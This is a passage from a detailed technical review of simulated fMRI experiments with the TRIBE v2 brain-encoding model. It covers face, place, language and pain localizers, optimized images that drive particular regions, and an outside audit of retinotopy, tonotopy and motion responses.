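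The curve comes from four people who supplied both the training and the test recordings. It shows that more hours of a person's data improve predictions for that person, but it doesn't test predictions of the average response in a group of strangers. Moussa and Toneva found that extra data could hurt those group predictions. They trained RABBiT on about 234 hours of recordings from six people watching *Friends*. When they added 63 hours from people listening to *The Moth*, the average correlation on four new stories fell from 0.117 to 0.108. The version trained on *Friends* alone, which used only the soundtrack, predicted group responses to speech better than TRIBE v2 did in auditory and temporal language areas. The two were about equal in frontal language areas, and TRIBE v2 predicted better in the precuneus, a region on the inner surface of the parietal lobe.

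## Simulated vision experiments: faces, places, bodies and written words

A visual localizer is a harder test for TRIBE v2 than a new film, because it consists of single pictures without movement, sound or story. d'Ascoli and colleagues ran the model on pictures from two Individual Brain Charting tasks: FaceBody, which includes faces, places, bodies, objects and characters, and Visu, a picture task from an earlier release of the dataset. They compared the predicted contrast maps with maps from real scans. In *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, Bladon and Bent (2026) of Duke University instead picked a brain region and searched for the image that would produce the strongest predicted response there.

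### From a picture to a contrast map

TRIBE v2 takes video, so Meta's team turned each picture into a still clip. They fed the clips to the model in random order, showing each picture for one second and starting a new one every eight seconds. They used unseen-subject mode, which predicts a typical viewer's response. For each picture, they kept the predicted response at five seconds after the picture appeared. To get the contrast for faces, they averaged these values over the face pictures and subtracted the average for the other categories, as in the example with vertices A and B.

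The blood response to a picture takes longer than eight seconds to fade completely. Five seconds after a picture appears, the response to the previous one, shown thirteen seconds ago, may still add a little to the signal. Because the pictures appear in random order, this leftover signal comes from every category about equally often and mostly cancels in the subtraction.

The predicted response rose in the ventral visual stream, a chain of areas along the underside of the brain that is important for recognizing things, and peaked after five seconds. d'Ascoli and colleagues point out that this delay is expected from blood flow. The timing is weak evidence that the model handles flashed pictures well, because the team had shifted the training recordings by five seconds, which largely built in a peak near that delay.

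People in the scanner saw the pictures in blocks, at a much faster pace. *CNeuroMod-THINGS, a densely-sampled fMRI dataset for visual neuroscience* (2026) describes a version of the same localizer that shows twelve pictures in about six seconds, each for 0.4 seconds. The standard version shows two pictures per second in four-second blocks, according to *Limb-selective regions in the lateral temporal lobe shrink from childhood to adulthood*. Responses to the pictures in a block add up, which helps them stand out from scanner noise. The model's output has no such noise, so Meta's team could use widely spaced single pictures. Their simulation reproduces the comparison between categories but not the scanning session, so it would not show whether the model is wrong about how responses build up over a block.

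### Which regions appeared

The predicted maps looked much like the real ones. They showed responses to faces in the fusiform face area, to places in the parahippocampal place area, to bodies in the extrastriate body area, and to written characters in the visual word-form area. The paper's text does not name a region for objects, the fifth category.

These regions are close together. *An empirical investigation of the benefit of increasing the temporal resolution* gives their average positions in up to 17 people. In the right hemisphere, the peak of the face area was about 19 millimeters from the peak of the place area and 27 millimeters from that of the body area. *An In-Silico Audit of Topographic Organization in a Multimodal Brain-Response Model* (Strawa, 2026) reports that neighboring vertices on TRIBE v2's surface are about 4 millimeters apart. A prediction that missed by about five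 vertices could therefore put the response to faces in the place area.

The best reason to take the result seriously is that nothing in the model's training labelled which moments of the videos contained a face or where the face area lies. The model had to learn the link between faces and one patch of the fusiform gyrus without those labels, and then apply it to photographs.

Other encoding models produce similar maps. *Mind-Omni* (2026) reports predictions for about 50 pictures each of bodies, faces and places from the Natural Scenes Dataset, a large collection of scans of people looking at photographs. Pictures of faces, including animal faces, produced strong predicted responses in the fusiform face area and in the occipital face area, a second face-selective region further back. The pattern held for all four people whose responses the model predicts. Unlike TRIBE v2, Mind-Omni received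 a written caption with each picture. Still, quite different designs seem able to learn category selectivity, so it is weak evidence that TRIBE v2's particular design is a good one.

### How Meta measured the match

To measure the resemblance, d'Ascoli and colleagues used an atlas that divides the cortex into 360 parcels, 180 in each hemisphere, with an average of 57 vertices per parcel. They averaged the predicted and measured z-scores separately within each parcel, then computed the correlation between the two sets of 360 averages. A correlation of 1 would mean that the predicted contrast rises and falls across the cortex in exact proportion to the measured one.

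The paper's text describes the correlation as significant but does not give its size or the test used. The statistics section covers only the encoding scores and the comparisons between models.

The team's choice of significance test matters because neighboring parcels tend to have similar values, as do matching parcels in the two hemispheres. With 360 independent pairs, any correlation above about 0.10 would be significant at the 5 percent level. If the 360 parcels carried only as much information as 30 independent ones, the threshold would be 0.36. A spin test, which Strawa used in his own study of the model, is a common way to account for this similarity. The researcher projects the map onto a sphere, then repeatedly rotates it at random and recomputes the correlation. Rotation keeps the map's smoothness but destroys its alignment with the anatomy. If few of the rotated maps match the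 real map as well as the unrotated one does, smoothness alone cannot explain the match.

Even a high and significant correlation can hide an error in the region that the localizer is supposed to find. Here is an invented contrast map for faces in which the model puts the peak in the wrong place:

| Parcels | Measured z-score | Predicted z-score |
|---|---|---|
| 2 parcels of the face area | 6 | 2 |
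| 2 parcels next to them | 2 | 6 |
| 18 other parcels that respond slightly more to faces | 2 | 2 |
| 20 parcels that respond more to places or objects | −4 | −4 |
| 318 remaining parcels | 0 | 0 |

The correlation over all 360 parcels is 0.93, but it would still be 0.92 if the model predicted no contrast in the face area and got everything else right. The face area makes up only two of the 360 parcels, and the correlation depends mostly on the parcels that respond more strongly to other categories.

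Meta's team partly guarded against this. In their plots of predicted against measured values, they colored the parcels that matter for each contrast, so a reader can check whether the face parcels score high on both. The plots would show an error as large as the one in the table, but they might not show a smaller one, because a parcel only approximates the region inside it. In *Robust memory of face moral values is encoded in the human caudate*, the area where a group of people responded more to faces than to scrambled faces covered 85 percent of the atlas's face parcel on the right but only 41 percent on the left. An average over the left parcel would mix vertices that respond to faces with many that don't.

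Counting vertices would be a stricter test. For motion, Strawa took the 1 percent of vertices with the strongest contrast and calculated what share of them lay inside the target area. The same test for faces would use the top 205 vertices. Bladon and Bent count 104 vertices in the atlas's face parcel, so the share could not exceed 51 percent, and a random map would reach about 0.5 percent. d'Ascoli and colleagues don't report this share for any of their localizers. Strawa considers experiments on categories viable with TRIBE v2, but he relies on Meta's results for faces, places, bodies and words.

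### Comparisons that are missing

For films and stories, Meta's team compared TRIBE v2 with a linear model that used the same features. They show no such comparison for the localizers, so it is unclear how much the transformer contributed to those results. V-JEPA 2, the frozen video network, had already learned from large amounts of video before the team used it with brain scans. Its features may already separate faces from houses well enough for a simple weighted sum to find the face area too.

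It would also help to know how well the other participants' maps predict each person's map. The measured maps for FaceBody come from at most nine participants, so they contain noise and individual quirks that no model could predict. Researchers could correlate each participant's map with the average of the others. A model correlation of 0.6 would look good if people typically matched the rest at 0.6, but much worse if they matched at 0.9. Ponce and colleagues' contrast maps have been on the public archive NeuroVault since 25 August 2026, one set per participant, so outside researchers can now do this calculation.

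Researchers could also test the model on individuals. Three participants in Courtois NeuroMod, the source of TRIBE v2's largest training set, completed six sessions of the localizer, according to *CNeuroMod-THINGS, a densely-sampled fMRI dataset for visual neuroscience*. Their subject numbers match three of the four people whose recordings Meta used. A version of the model with an output layer for each of them could simulate the localizer, and researchers could compare the predicted location of each face area with its location in that person's scan. The release does not include these individual layers, so anyone outside Meta would have to train them first.

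### Problems for anyone repeating the experiment

The paper gives conflicting accounts of how the team made the predicted maps. According to the methods section, they took the response at five seconds and subtracted, as described above. According to the caption of the results figure, they instead fitted a general linear model to the whole predicted time course to produce z-scores.

Subtraction and z-scores can give different maps. Suppose two parcels have the same predicted difference between faces and other pictures, 0.10, but responses to individual faces have a standard deviation of 0.1 in the first and 0.4 in the second. With 50 faces, and ignoring the uncertainty in the other categories, the standard errors are 0.1/√50 ≈ 0.014 and 0.4/√50 ≈ 0.057. The z-scores are then about 7 and 1.8, whereas subtraction gives 0.10 for both.

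The example also shows that a high z-score means something different in a simulation. In a real scan, much of the standard error comes from noise in the recording. TRIBE v2 always returns the same prediction for the same input, so the standard error reflects only variation between pictures and whatever the statistical model fails to fit. A tiny predicted difference can therefore have a high z-score. The correlation across parcels doesn't show that the difference is tiny either, because it stays the same if every prediction is ten times too small.

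The paper also matches nine region names, in order, to only eight atlas labels. The last five names, which belong to the language experiments, fit the last five labels, so three labels (FFC, V4t and PH) remain for four visual regions. FFC, the fusiform face complex, must be the face area. If the order holds for the next two, V4t is the body area, PH is the place area and the word-form area has no label. But Bladon and Bent used the same atlas and defined the place area as three other parcels, PHA1 to PHA3, and the atlas groups PH with the visual areas around the motion area MT. Perhaps PH is meant to be the word-form area and the label for the place area was left out. The missing label doesn't affect the correlation over all 360 parcels, but it does affect which colored points a reader should look at.

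Timing is easier to get wrong. The methods' "one second every eight seconds" means seven seconds between pictures, while the caption's "interval of 8 seconds" could mean eight. The methods also don't specify what the model received between pictures, such as a black or gray screen. This matters because V-JEPA 2 receives four seconds of video at a time, so a one-second picture fills at most a quarter of its frames and the gap fills the rest. The released software also keeps the five-second shift in its output, so a researcher who looked up the fifth second after a picture would get the response at about ten seconds, well past the peak.

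### Searching for the image that drives a region

A localizer starts with pictures that an experimenter chose and asks where the response is strongest. Bladon and Bent started with the region. They used gradient ascent, a method in which a program repeatedly makes small changes to an image, each time in the direction that raises a chosen score. The score was

J = mean prediction in the target region − mean prediction in the rest of the cortex − 0.001 × ‖S‖²

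S is the list of wave patterns that add up to the image. The second term is there because nearby regions tend to respond together in the model. Without it, the search found images that drove much of the visual cortex at once. The last term discourages images made of strong, fine-grained texture.

Each search ran for 3,000 steps on a gray image, which the program repeated as 64 identical frames to make a still video with no sound or text. Bladon and Bent ran five searches for each of seven regions, each from a different random starting point, and did not change V-JEPA 2 or TRIBE v2.

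All five images for the face area had face-like parts such as eyes, the ridge of a nose or the outline of a jaw, though not in the same arrangement. The images for early visual areas had small oriented edges and swirls, which grew larger from V1 to V4. The images for MT had streaks that resembled frozen motion.

The place area produced only parallel lines, mostly horizontal and diagonal, in all five searches. Bladon and Bent decline to call them scenes or architecture and write that they are least comfortable interpreting this region. Rooms and buildings are full of straight lines, so the pattern is at least compatible with a region for places. It also raises a doubt about the simulated localizer. The places in FaceBody are corridors and houses, so a model whose place area responded to any long straight lines might well pass that test. Testing the model on pictures of beaches and forests,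 and on pictures of fences and striped cloth, would separate the two explanations.

The predicted responses clearly separate faces from places. The best image for the face area produced a response of 0.339 there and −0.147 in the place area, while the best image for the place area produced 0.266 there and −0.125 in the face area. The scoring method did little to encourage this separation, because it penalized the average response across the rest of the cortex, about 20,000 vertices, of which only 194 are in the place area.

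How face-like the images look depends partly on choices that Bladon and Bent made. When they allowed color, the search reached almost the same predicted response, 0.343, but covered the face with a fine pink and teal texture. They attribute this to the search exploiting quirks of V-JEPA 2's features, and chose gray images because these measure the response to faces more faithfully. In the figure showing all the images, they also replaced one of the five for the face area with the clearest face their method had ever produced. They disclose this and note that the image with the highest predicted response was not clearly the most face-like. Nobody else judged the images, so "face-like" is the judgment of two researchers who knew which region they had targeted.

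Earlier studies of this kind mostly kept their images realistic. *In Silico Mapping of Visual Categorical Selectivity Across the Whole Brain* (2025), for example, used an encoding model to rank existing photographs by how strongly each would activate a parcel. Others used an image generator, which has learned what real pictures look like. Bladon and Bent object that a generator can produce a face because it is good at making faces, even if the brain model's face area is poorly tuned. Their search avoids that problem, but nothing keeps its images close to what a person might see.

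### An image that beats a real face

For comparison, Bladon and Bent ran one photograph of a face, one line drawing and five images of random noise through the model in the same gray, motionless format.

| Image | Predicted response in the face area |
|---|---|
| Random noise (average of five) | −0.020 |
| Line drawing of a face | 0.039 |
| Photograph of a face | 0.080 |
| Optimized image | 0.339 |

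The predicted response in the face area was about four times as strong for the optimized image as for the photograph. The exact ratio means little, because zero on this scale is the average level during a training recording rather than the absence of a response. With the response to noise as the baseline, the ratio is 0.359/0.100, or 3.6. Only one photograph was tested, and another face could have given a quite different ratio.

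The photograph's score is surprisingly low. *Can a Neural Encoding Model Replicate an fMRI Visualization Study?* (2026) reports that TRIBE v2's predictions for a 52-second color video with sound averaged 0.07 and mostly fell between −0.35 and 0.54. The range is only a rough guide because it is not specific to the face area, but by that measure the photograph scores close to average and the optimized image scores high without being extreme. TRIBE v2 was trained on films, so a gray, silent, still portrait is unusual input, and part of the gap between the two images' scores may come from a weak response to the photograph. Bladon and Bent did not test a moving face in color.

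TRIBE v2 averages features over all the patches of an image, which may also widen the gap. Suppose a patch with part of a face counts as 1 and any other patch as 0. A portrait in which the face fills a third of the frame then averages about 0.33, while an image with bits of eyes and noses everywhere averages 1, even though it doesn't look like a person. Varying the size of the face in the photograph would test this.

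A higher predicted response does not mean that an image is a better example of a face. The model has learned which responses go with the pictures in its training videos, but that training does not determine what it should predict for images unlike any of them. A search over all possible images for the highest predicted response will therefore find images for which the prediction is too high. Ranking a large set of odd candidate images has the same weakness in a milder form, since the top-ranked images will include some for which the model is wrong.

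This risk is much smaller for the simulated localizers. They use pictures of ordinary things that an experimenter chose beforehand and average over many pictures in each category, so an error on one picture has little effect. The risk is greater for researchers who want to use the model to design new stimuli, such as abstract patterns, distorted faces or images meant to activate one region but not its neighbor.

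The optimized image might still excite a real face area more than a photograph does. In a study in the Vision Sciences Society's *Functional Organization of Visual Pathways 2*, 12 people in a scanner viewed images synthesized with a different system, BrainDiVE, and the target regions responded more selectively to them than to natural images. Bladon and Bent have not shown their images to anyone in a scanner, and list comparisons with human observers and real fMRI as future work.

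## Simulated language experiments: speech, sentences and descriptions of pain

D'Ascoli and colleagues also simulated five language contrasts from IBC. Their visual simulations used the same pictures that people saw in the scanner, but only one language simulation kept the original material. For the others, the team either used a different film or translated French text into English and turned it into synthetic speech.

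| Contrast | What IBC participants did | What TRIBE v2 received | Regions the team reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film scenes with speech minus scenes without | Watched a shortened Hitchcock episode in French | Scenes from *Friends* and other Algonauts material | A5; less strongly the superior temporal sulcus and Broca's area |
| Speech minus natural sounds | Listened to short recordings | Recordings from the IBC task | The same three |
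| Emotional minus physical pain | Read stories in French and rated the character's pain | The stories in English, as synthetic speech and text | Temporo-parietal junction, middle temporal gyrus |
| Sentences minus word lists | Read French words one at a time, then judged a test word | English synthetic speech and text | Temporo-parietal junction, mainly on the left |
| Complex minus simple sentences | The same | The same | Broca's area, mainly on the left |

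A5 is part of the auditory cortex, beyond the area where sound signals first arrive. The superior temporal sulcus is a long groove below it, and the middle temporal gyrus is the ridge below that groove. Broca's area, for which the team used atlas area 45, is in the frontal lobe. The temporo-parietal junction is where the temporal and parietal lobes meet, toward the back of the brain.

### Speech in a film and speech among other sounds

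The film task, called Bang, comes from a study of how aging affects the brain's response to films. In *Individual Brain Charting dataset extension, second release of high-resolution fMRI data*, Pinho, Amadon and colleagues (2020) used it to study speech comprehension. Eleven people watched "Bang! You're Dead", an episode of *Alfred Hitchcock Presents*, in a French version cut from 25 minutes to just under eight. The contrast compares scenes with dialogue to scenes without it. The scenes with dialogue probably also show more faces and moving lips, so they differ in more than language.

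The film was not available for download, so Meta's team took segments with and without speech from the Algonauts material, the part of NeuroMod that supplied most of TRIBE v2's training hours. The team had kept some of this material out of training to check the model, but d'Ascoli and colleagues don't say whether the segments came from that portion. If they came from the training portion, the model had already learned to reproduce scans of people watching the same scenes, including the average difference between scenes with and without speech.

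The film contrast is therefore the weakest of the five tests of generalization. The match cannot be pure memorization, because the measured map comes from other people watching another film in another language. But researchers could learn much the same thing without a model by comparing the NeuroMod scans directly with the IBC scans.

The Decoder captioned this kind of comparison "speech versus silence", but a film scene without dialogue is rarely silent, since it may have music or footsteps. The distinction matters because any sound would activate the auditory cortex more than silence does.

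The second contrast controls for sound more tightly. In a task called ARCHI Social, Pinho and colleagues had participants listen passively to short samples of human voices and natural sounds. The early auditory areas respond to both, so much of their response should cancel out. Meta's team played the recordings to the model in random order, with eight seconds between them. The simulation needed no translation or synthetic speech, which makes it the most faithful of the five. Which recordings the team used is unclear, because the figure caption names ARCHI Social and the methods section names a task called "Audio".

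D'Ascoli and colleagues call both contrasts localizers of the language network, but A5, the region that stood out most, is an auditory area. A region that responds to human voices, whatever the words mean, would also appear in these maps. A stricter contrast, which the team did not simulate, compares natural speech with a distorted version of the same recording. *Differential Tracking of Linguistic vs. Mental State Content in Naturalistic Stimuli* reports that this contrast finds the same regions as the standard reading localizer for language.

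Both contrasts are also easy for TRIBE v2 for a reason that has little to do with language. The text stream contains only zeros when nobody speaks. If the team supplied transcripts of the speech, as the model's design calls for, the presence or absence of text alone could produce much of the predicted difference. The model would still have had to learn where in the cortex that difference appears.

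### Stories about physical and emotional pain

The pain contrast comes from Rebecca Saxe's laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Bruneau, Pluta and Saxe (2012), in *Distinct roles of the ‘Shared Pain’ and ‘Theory of Mind’ networks*, compared stories about physical pain with stories about emotional pain. The physical pain stories activated a set of regions they call the Shared Pain network. Bruneau, Dufour and Saxe (2013), in *How We Know It Hurts*, gave 41 people 96 stories that ranged from neutral to extremely negative, and again found distinct responses to physical and emotional suffering. IBC took its version from Jacoby, Bruneau and colleagues (2016), in *Localizing Pain Matrix and Theory of Mind networks*, who used both verbal and non-verbal material.

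Theory of mind is the ability to reason about what other people think, want and feel. Understanding a story about a betrayal requires much more of it than understanding one about a broken ankle. *Somatic and vicarious pain are represented by dissociable multivariate brain patterns* lists the regions that respond reliably when people think about others' minds. These regions are distinct from the pain circuitry and include the temporo-parietal junction, the superior temporal sulcus and two areas on the inner surface of the brain. Subtracting the response to physical pain from the response to emotional pain should therefore give positive values in the theory-of-mind regions and negative values in the pain circuitry.

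IBC participants had twelve seconds to read each story and six seconds to rate the character's pain as none, mild, moderate or strong. Each of the two runs had ten stories, so each person's map comes from only 20 stories.

Pinho and colleagues obtained the stories from Saxe's laboratory and translated them into French for their participants, who were all native French speakers. Meta's team then translated the French back into English. A text-to-speech program read the English text aloud, and speech recognition software identified when each word was spoken. Saxe's laboratory offers its localizer material online, so a researcher repeating the simulation could use the original stories and skip both translations.

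D'Ascoli and colleagues report that the model "correctly recovers" the temporo-parietal junction and the middle temporal gyrus. They describe these as regions for emotional processing, but the localizer was designed to find theory-of-mind regions. A response in the temporo-parietal junction fits that purpose and is not evidence that the model has located emotion. They also don't report the other half of the contrast, whether the model predicted a stronger response to physical pain in pain-related regions. If it didn't, the model might have learned only that stories about relationships activate the temporo-parietal junction.

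People read the stories but the model received speech, which could affect how well their results match. In *Common and distinct neural correlates of social interaction perception*, Miao, Jung and colleagues scanned 90 people during written and spoken narratives and mapped the brain activity associated with theory of mind. The written and spoken maps correlated at 0.57, compared with 0.83 for the perception of social interaction. The 0.57 is only a rough guide here, because the maps were based on moment-by-moment ratings of the narratives rather than a contrast between two kinds of story. Still, it suggests that even a perfect model of a listener would match readers imperfectly on this task.

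A film version would avoid the problem. Individual Brain Charting's *All tasks*, a catalog of the dataset's experiments, includes a task in which participants watched Pixar's short film *Partly Cloudy*. It contrasts scenes in which characters' beliefs, desires or emotions change with scenes in which characters are in physical pain. TRIBE v2 was trained largely on films and could process this one without translation or synthetic speech. Meta's published simulations did not include this task.

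### Sentences, word lists and grammar

The last two contrasts come from one reading task. Individual Brain Charting (IBC) adapted it from a 2006 study by Humphries and colleagues, which used spoken sentences to separate the processing of grammar from that of meaning. In the IBC version, ten words appeared on a screen one at a time for 0.4 seconds each. A test word followed, and participants pressed a button to show whether it had been in the sequence.

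A word list contains real words that do not form a sentence. Subtracting the response to word lists from the response to sentences removes most of the response due to seeing letters and recognizing words. The remainder should reflect combining words into a larger meaning.

The other contrast compares simple and complex sentences, all of them meaningful. A simple sentence has one clause, as in "The old dog chased my neighbor's cat across the garden". A complex sentence has at least two, as in "The dog that chased the cat belongs to my neighbor". Both examples are invented. The difference in predicted brain activity should reflect the extra grammatical processing that complex sentences require.

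Pinho and colleagues collected 60 trials of each kind from each person, so these maps are based on far more data than the pain map. Their task also included three kinds of sequence that Meta's team left out: grammatical sentences with made-up content words, lists of made-up words, and strings of consonants. A translation program can't process any of these normally, and nobody can pronounce a string of consonants. Without them, the team never simulated the most widely used language localizer, which compares sentences with made-up words. The made-up sentences would also have helped test whether the model predicts a response to grammar when the words mean nothing.

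For both contrasts, d'Ascoli and colleagues report that the predicted response lay more in the left hemisphere, as expected for language, but they don't quantify the asymmetry. A common measure is (L − R)/(L + R), where L and R are the total responses on the left and right, so L = 60 and R = 40 gives 0.2. Comparing this value between the predicted and measured maps would show whether the model gets the degree of asymmetry right as well as the direction.

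They also report stronger responses to sentences in the temporo-parietal junction, which they describe as a semantic region, and to complex sentences in Broca's area. For the temporo-parietal junction they used a single atlas parcel, PGi, which had also counted as a success in the pain contrast. Unlike word lists, sentences often describe people doing things, so this contrast can't separate a response to the sentences' combined meaning from a response to the people they bring to mind.

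### What changes when a reading task becomes speech

D'Ascoli and colleagues say they made the synthetic speech because they needed word timings. This is a good reason for the pain stories, since participants read a whole story at their own pace. But the protocol for the sentence task already fixed the timing at one word every 0.4 seconds, so the team could have given the model the text on that schedule, without sound. TRIBE v2 can run on text alone because its training included examples with missing streams.

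Adding a voice creates differences between sentences and lists that were absent in the original scanning experiment. A text-to-speech program will probably read a sentence with a natural melody and a list with a flatter one, or with pauses between the words. The model's audio network picks up these differences, so they may account for part of the predicted contrast between sentences and lists.

Pace also affects the text stream, because the software sums the features of all words in the same half second. If the voice spoke sentences at three words per second and lists at two, each half second would contain an average of 1.5 words for sentences and 1 for lists. The summed features would then tend to be larger for sentences, even if grammar and meaning had no effect.

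Translation causes fewer problems for sentences than for word lists. A competent translation usually keeps a relative clause, though ten French words may become nine or twelve English ones. A word list has no context to show whether the French *avocat*, for example, means a lawyer or an avocado.

The simulation also leaves out the participants' task, because TRIBE v2 has no input for instructions or effort. Remembering ten unrelated words for the test is harder than remembering a sentence, so some of the measured difference between the two may come from memory effort.

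The change to speech most clearly affects the predicted time course. For simple sentences, the model's response began after three seconds in the primary auditory cortex, then spread to the language network. This is reasonable for listening, but the IBC participants were reading, so their responses to the words would have begun in the visual cortex. The contrasts remove most of this mismatch because both conditions in each experiment are presented through the same sense.

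### From predicted responses to contrast maps

For pictures, Meta's team could use the predicted response at five seconds. A single moment is a poor summary of the response to a twelve-second story or a long film scene, so for language they fitted a general linear model, as researchers do with real scans.

In the IBC analysis, Pinho and colleagues mark when each stimulus starts and how long it lasts, then blur this timeline with the standard blood response. The expected response is therefore larger and longer for a four-second sentence than for a one-second picture, so a sentence that takes five seconds to say instead of four does not automatically produce a higher estimate.

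In the simulation, the model's predicted response should replace the scanner recording. But D'Ascoli and colleagues write that they made the expected time courses by blurring the predicted response. Taken literally, this would apply the slow blood response twice and use the prediction to explain itself. The wording is probably a mistake, since the rest of the sentence closely follows Pinho and colleagues' description, in which the task timelines are blurred.

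Anyone repeating the analysis also has to undo the five-second shift in Meta's released software, because a standard linear model is designed for brain responses that lag the stimulus. If trials come every ten seconds, as in the IBC reading task, a five-second error would line up each expected peak with the dip between two responses. The map could then show weak or reversed contrasts even if TRIBE v2's predictions were accurate.

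### How closely the maps agree

Meta's team plotted predicted against measured z-scores for the 360 parcels, as in the visual experiments. They described the correlation for pictures as significant. For language they write of a "striking qualitative agreement", but their discussion of the results gives no correlation or significance test for any of the five contrasts. The main evidence is therefore the regions they name, which a reader would expect in advance. The match was uneven even in these regions, since the superior temporal sulcus and Broca's area stood out less than A5 in the two speech contrasts.

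The contrast between complex and simple sentences is the most likely to match the measured map poorly, because the two conditions are so similar. Suppose the model's predicted response to each condition is typically off by 0.05, independently of the other. The difference between the two predictions is then off by about √(0.05² + 0.05²) ≈ 0.07. If speech produces a response of 1.0 and natural sounds 0.2, that error is 9 percent of the true difference. If complex sentences produce 1.1 and simple ones 1.0, it is 70 percent. Noise in the real scans affects the measured map in the same way. A good match on this contrast would therefore be more impressive than one on speech, and it would be useful to have a separate correlation for each.

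Because the simulations departed from the original protocols, any disagreement with the original results would be hard to interpret. If Broca's area had not appeared for complex sentences, the cause could have been the model, the translation, the synthetic voice or the missing memory task. Agreement is easier to accept, because the human language network changes little with language and mode of presentation. *Composition is the Core Driver of the Language-selective Network* describes the contrast between sentences and made-up words as robust to changes in materials, language, task and mode of presentation. *Comprehension of computer code relies primarily on domain-general executive brain regions* reports that this contrast activates the same regions whether people read or listen. A good model of someone listening to English should therefore produce roughly the same map as someone reading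 French. This evidence applies less directly to the contrasts Meta simulated, because none of them uses made-up words. Miao and colleagues' results also suggest that theory of mind depends more on the mode of presentation.

In the pain and sentence experiments, TRIBE v2 received only spoken English with its transcript. The results therefore don't show that it has captured something about language that is independent of whether people read or listen, and of which language they use. The experiments rely on human brains having this independence, but the model could match the maps without it.

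A researcher could easily test the model for this by giving it the same sentences in French and English, each as speech and as text alone, and comparing the four maps. The hardest version would show the words on a screen, as IBC did. TRIBE v2 takes its text from a transcript and has no component that turns a picture of a word into text, so any response in the language network would have to come from what its video network picks up from the shapes of the letters.

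## Outside tests: visual position, pitch, motion and charts

The localizers Meta simulated compare kinds of stimulus, such as faces with places or sentences with word lists. Sensory areas also have a finer layout, in which neighboring points on the cortex respond to neighboring positions in the field of view or to neighboring pitches. Meta's team did not report whether TRIBE v2 reproduces this layout. Jakub Strawa tested for it in an audit dated 16 November 2026, using about eight hours of self-funded GPU time. The model put the response to motion in the right place but produced no pitch map and no usable map of visual position.

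### Maps in the visual and auditory cortex

Retinotopy is the layout of the early visual areas by position in the field of view. Researchers describe a position by its polar angle, which is its direction from the point a person is looking at, like that of a clock hand, and its eccentricity, which is its distance from that point. In the primary visual cortex, V1, the eccentricity that each patch responds to most strongly changes along one direction of the surface, and the polar angle changes roughly at right angles to it. An object in the left half of the field of view activates V1 in the right hemisphere.

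Tonotopy is the corresponding layout for pitch. Each point in the primary auditory cortex (A1) responds most to one frequency, and this best frequency changes gradually along the surface. Strawa looked for the gradient replicated most often in people, which runs from high frequencies at the back inner end of A1 to low frequencies at the front outer end. Researchers still dispute the gradient's exact orientation.

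MT+ is a small region toward the back and side of the brain that responds more to moving things than to still ones. It consists of the area MT and its neighbor MST. As with a face localizer, a model can pass this test if the response appears in the right place, even without any map inside the region.

Strawa wrote down four expectations before he ran the model. He expected no polar-angle map and no stronger response on the side of the brain opposite the stimulus, because TRIBE v2 averages its video features over the whole image. He expected a partial eccentricity gradient, since that average changes when a ring on the screen grows. He expected motion to activate MT+, because V-JEPA 2 is a video network and Meta's team had found a motion-like component in the output layer. He left the question of pitch open, because the model does not average its sound features over frequency but was trained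 mostly on speech and film soundtracks.

### Checkerboards, dots and tones

The stimuli were the standard ones for mapping each system in people. For vision, Strawa made videos of a checkerboard wedge that rotates like a clock hand and a checkerboard ring that grows from near the center to the edge of the frame or shrinks back. If a vertex is tuned to the three o'clock position, its response should rise each time the wedge passes there. Similarly, if it is tuned to a certain distance from the center, its response should rise when the ring reaches that distance.

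From the two videos together, a program estimates the vertex's population receptive field, the part of the view to which that patch of cortex responds. Apart from the delay in blood flow, the standard model of the response is

r(t) = Σ s(x, y, t) · exp(−[(x − x₀)² + (y − y₀)²] / 2σ²)

Here s is 1 wherever the checkerboard covers the point (x, y) at time t and 0 elsewhere, and the sum runs over all points of the image. The program tries many centers (x₀, y₀) and sizes σ and keeps the combination that best matches the time course from TRIBE v2.

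A simpler video showed a flickering checkerboard in the left half of the frame, then in the right half, with blank periods for comparison. To test motion, Strawa compared stationary dots with dots moving along lines through the center.

For pitch he used one rising and one falling sweep of tones between 175 Hz and 5.6 kHz, in ten half-octave steps. A late response looks like a preference for a higher pitch in a rising sweep and a lower pitch in a falling one, so fitting both together separates delay from preference. This mattered because the predicted responses to tones peaked two to three seconds later than the model's built-in five-second lag would suggest.

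### Artificial responses with a known answer

Before analyzing TRIBE v2, Strawa checked whether his method could detect a map if one existed. He ran the whole analysis on a stand-in, a simple program that produces artificial responses. In one setting, each vertex in the early visual areas had the receptive field that a human atlas lists for it, and A1 had a smooth frequency gradient. In the other, visual vertices responded only to global properties such as the stimulated area and the wedge's orientation, and auditory vertices responded only to whether there was any sound. This second setting imitates what TRIBE v2 should produce if averaging removes position and the model has no tonotopy.

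Because TRIBE v2's output does not vary between trials, he tested significance with the spin test, which compares a map's fit to the anatomy with the fit of randomly rotated copies. The p-value is the share of copies that fit at least as well as the original. For the tones, he also shuffled the frequency band labels.

The effect size d below is the difference between two average responses divided by their standard deviation.

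| Test | Stand-in with maps | Stand-in without maps | TRIBE v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger response in opposite V1 (d) | 2.73 | 0.01 | 0.048 |
| Polar angle, correlation with human atlas | 0.997 | −0.01 | −0.024 |
| Receptive fields on the correct side | 100% | 52–57% | 61% |
| Eccentricity, correlation with human atlas | 0.991 | 0.01 to 0.12 | −0.129 |
| Frequency gradient along A1 (correlation) | −0.99 | 0.12 | −0.067 |
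| Spread of best frequencies (octaves) | 2.0 | 0.0 | 0.14 |
| Moving minus still dots in MT+ (d) | 3.95 | 3.90 | 4.31 |

The method clearly distinguishes a strong map from no map. Whether it would detect a weak one is less clear, because the maps Strawa planted were almost perfect. He also planted the motion response in both settings, so the motion test has no negative control.

### No map of visual position

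When the checkerboard flickered on one side, TRIBE v2 predicted almost the same response in V1 on both sides of the brain (d = 0.048, p = 0.237). The polar angles Strawa fitted did not correlate with those in the human atlas (r = −0.024, p = 0.595). Both results held when he narrowed the wedge from 45 to 30 degrees or widened it to 90 (for the polar angles), when he changed the assumed size of the picture, and when he removed the silent soundtrack from the videos.

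The receptive-field model still fitted every vertex in V1, V2 and V3 well enough to pass his quality threshold. A good fit shows only that the predicted response rises and falls with the stimulus. In a map, different vertices must also respond most to different positions, but the fitted maps were nearly uniform across all three areas.

d'Ascoli and colleagues had expected averaging to hurt predictions in these areas, and the audit puts numbers on how much is missing. The cause is still an inference, since Strawa did not modify the model. He doubts that more training of the current design would restore the map. A direct test would be to average the video features separately for the left and right halves of the image, train the model again, and see whether the opposite-side response appears. This would only double the number of video features.

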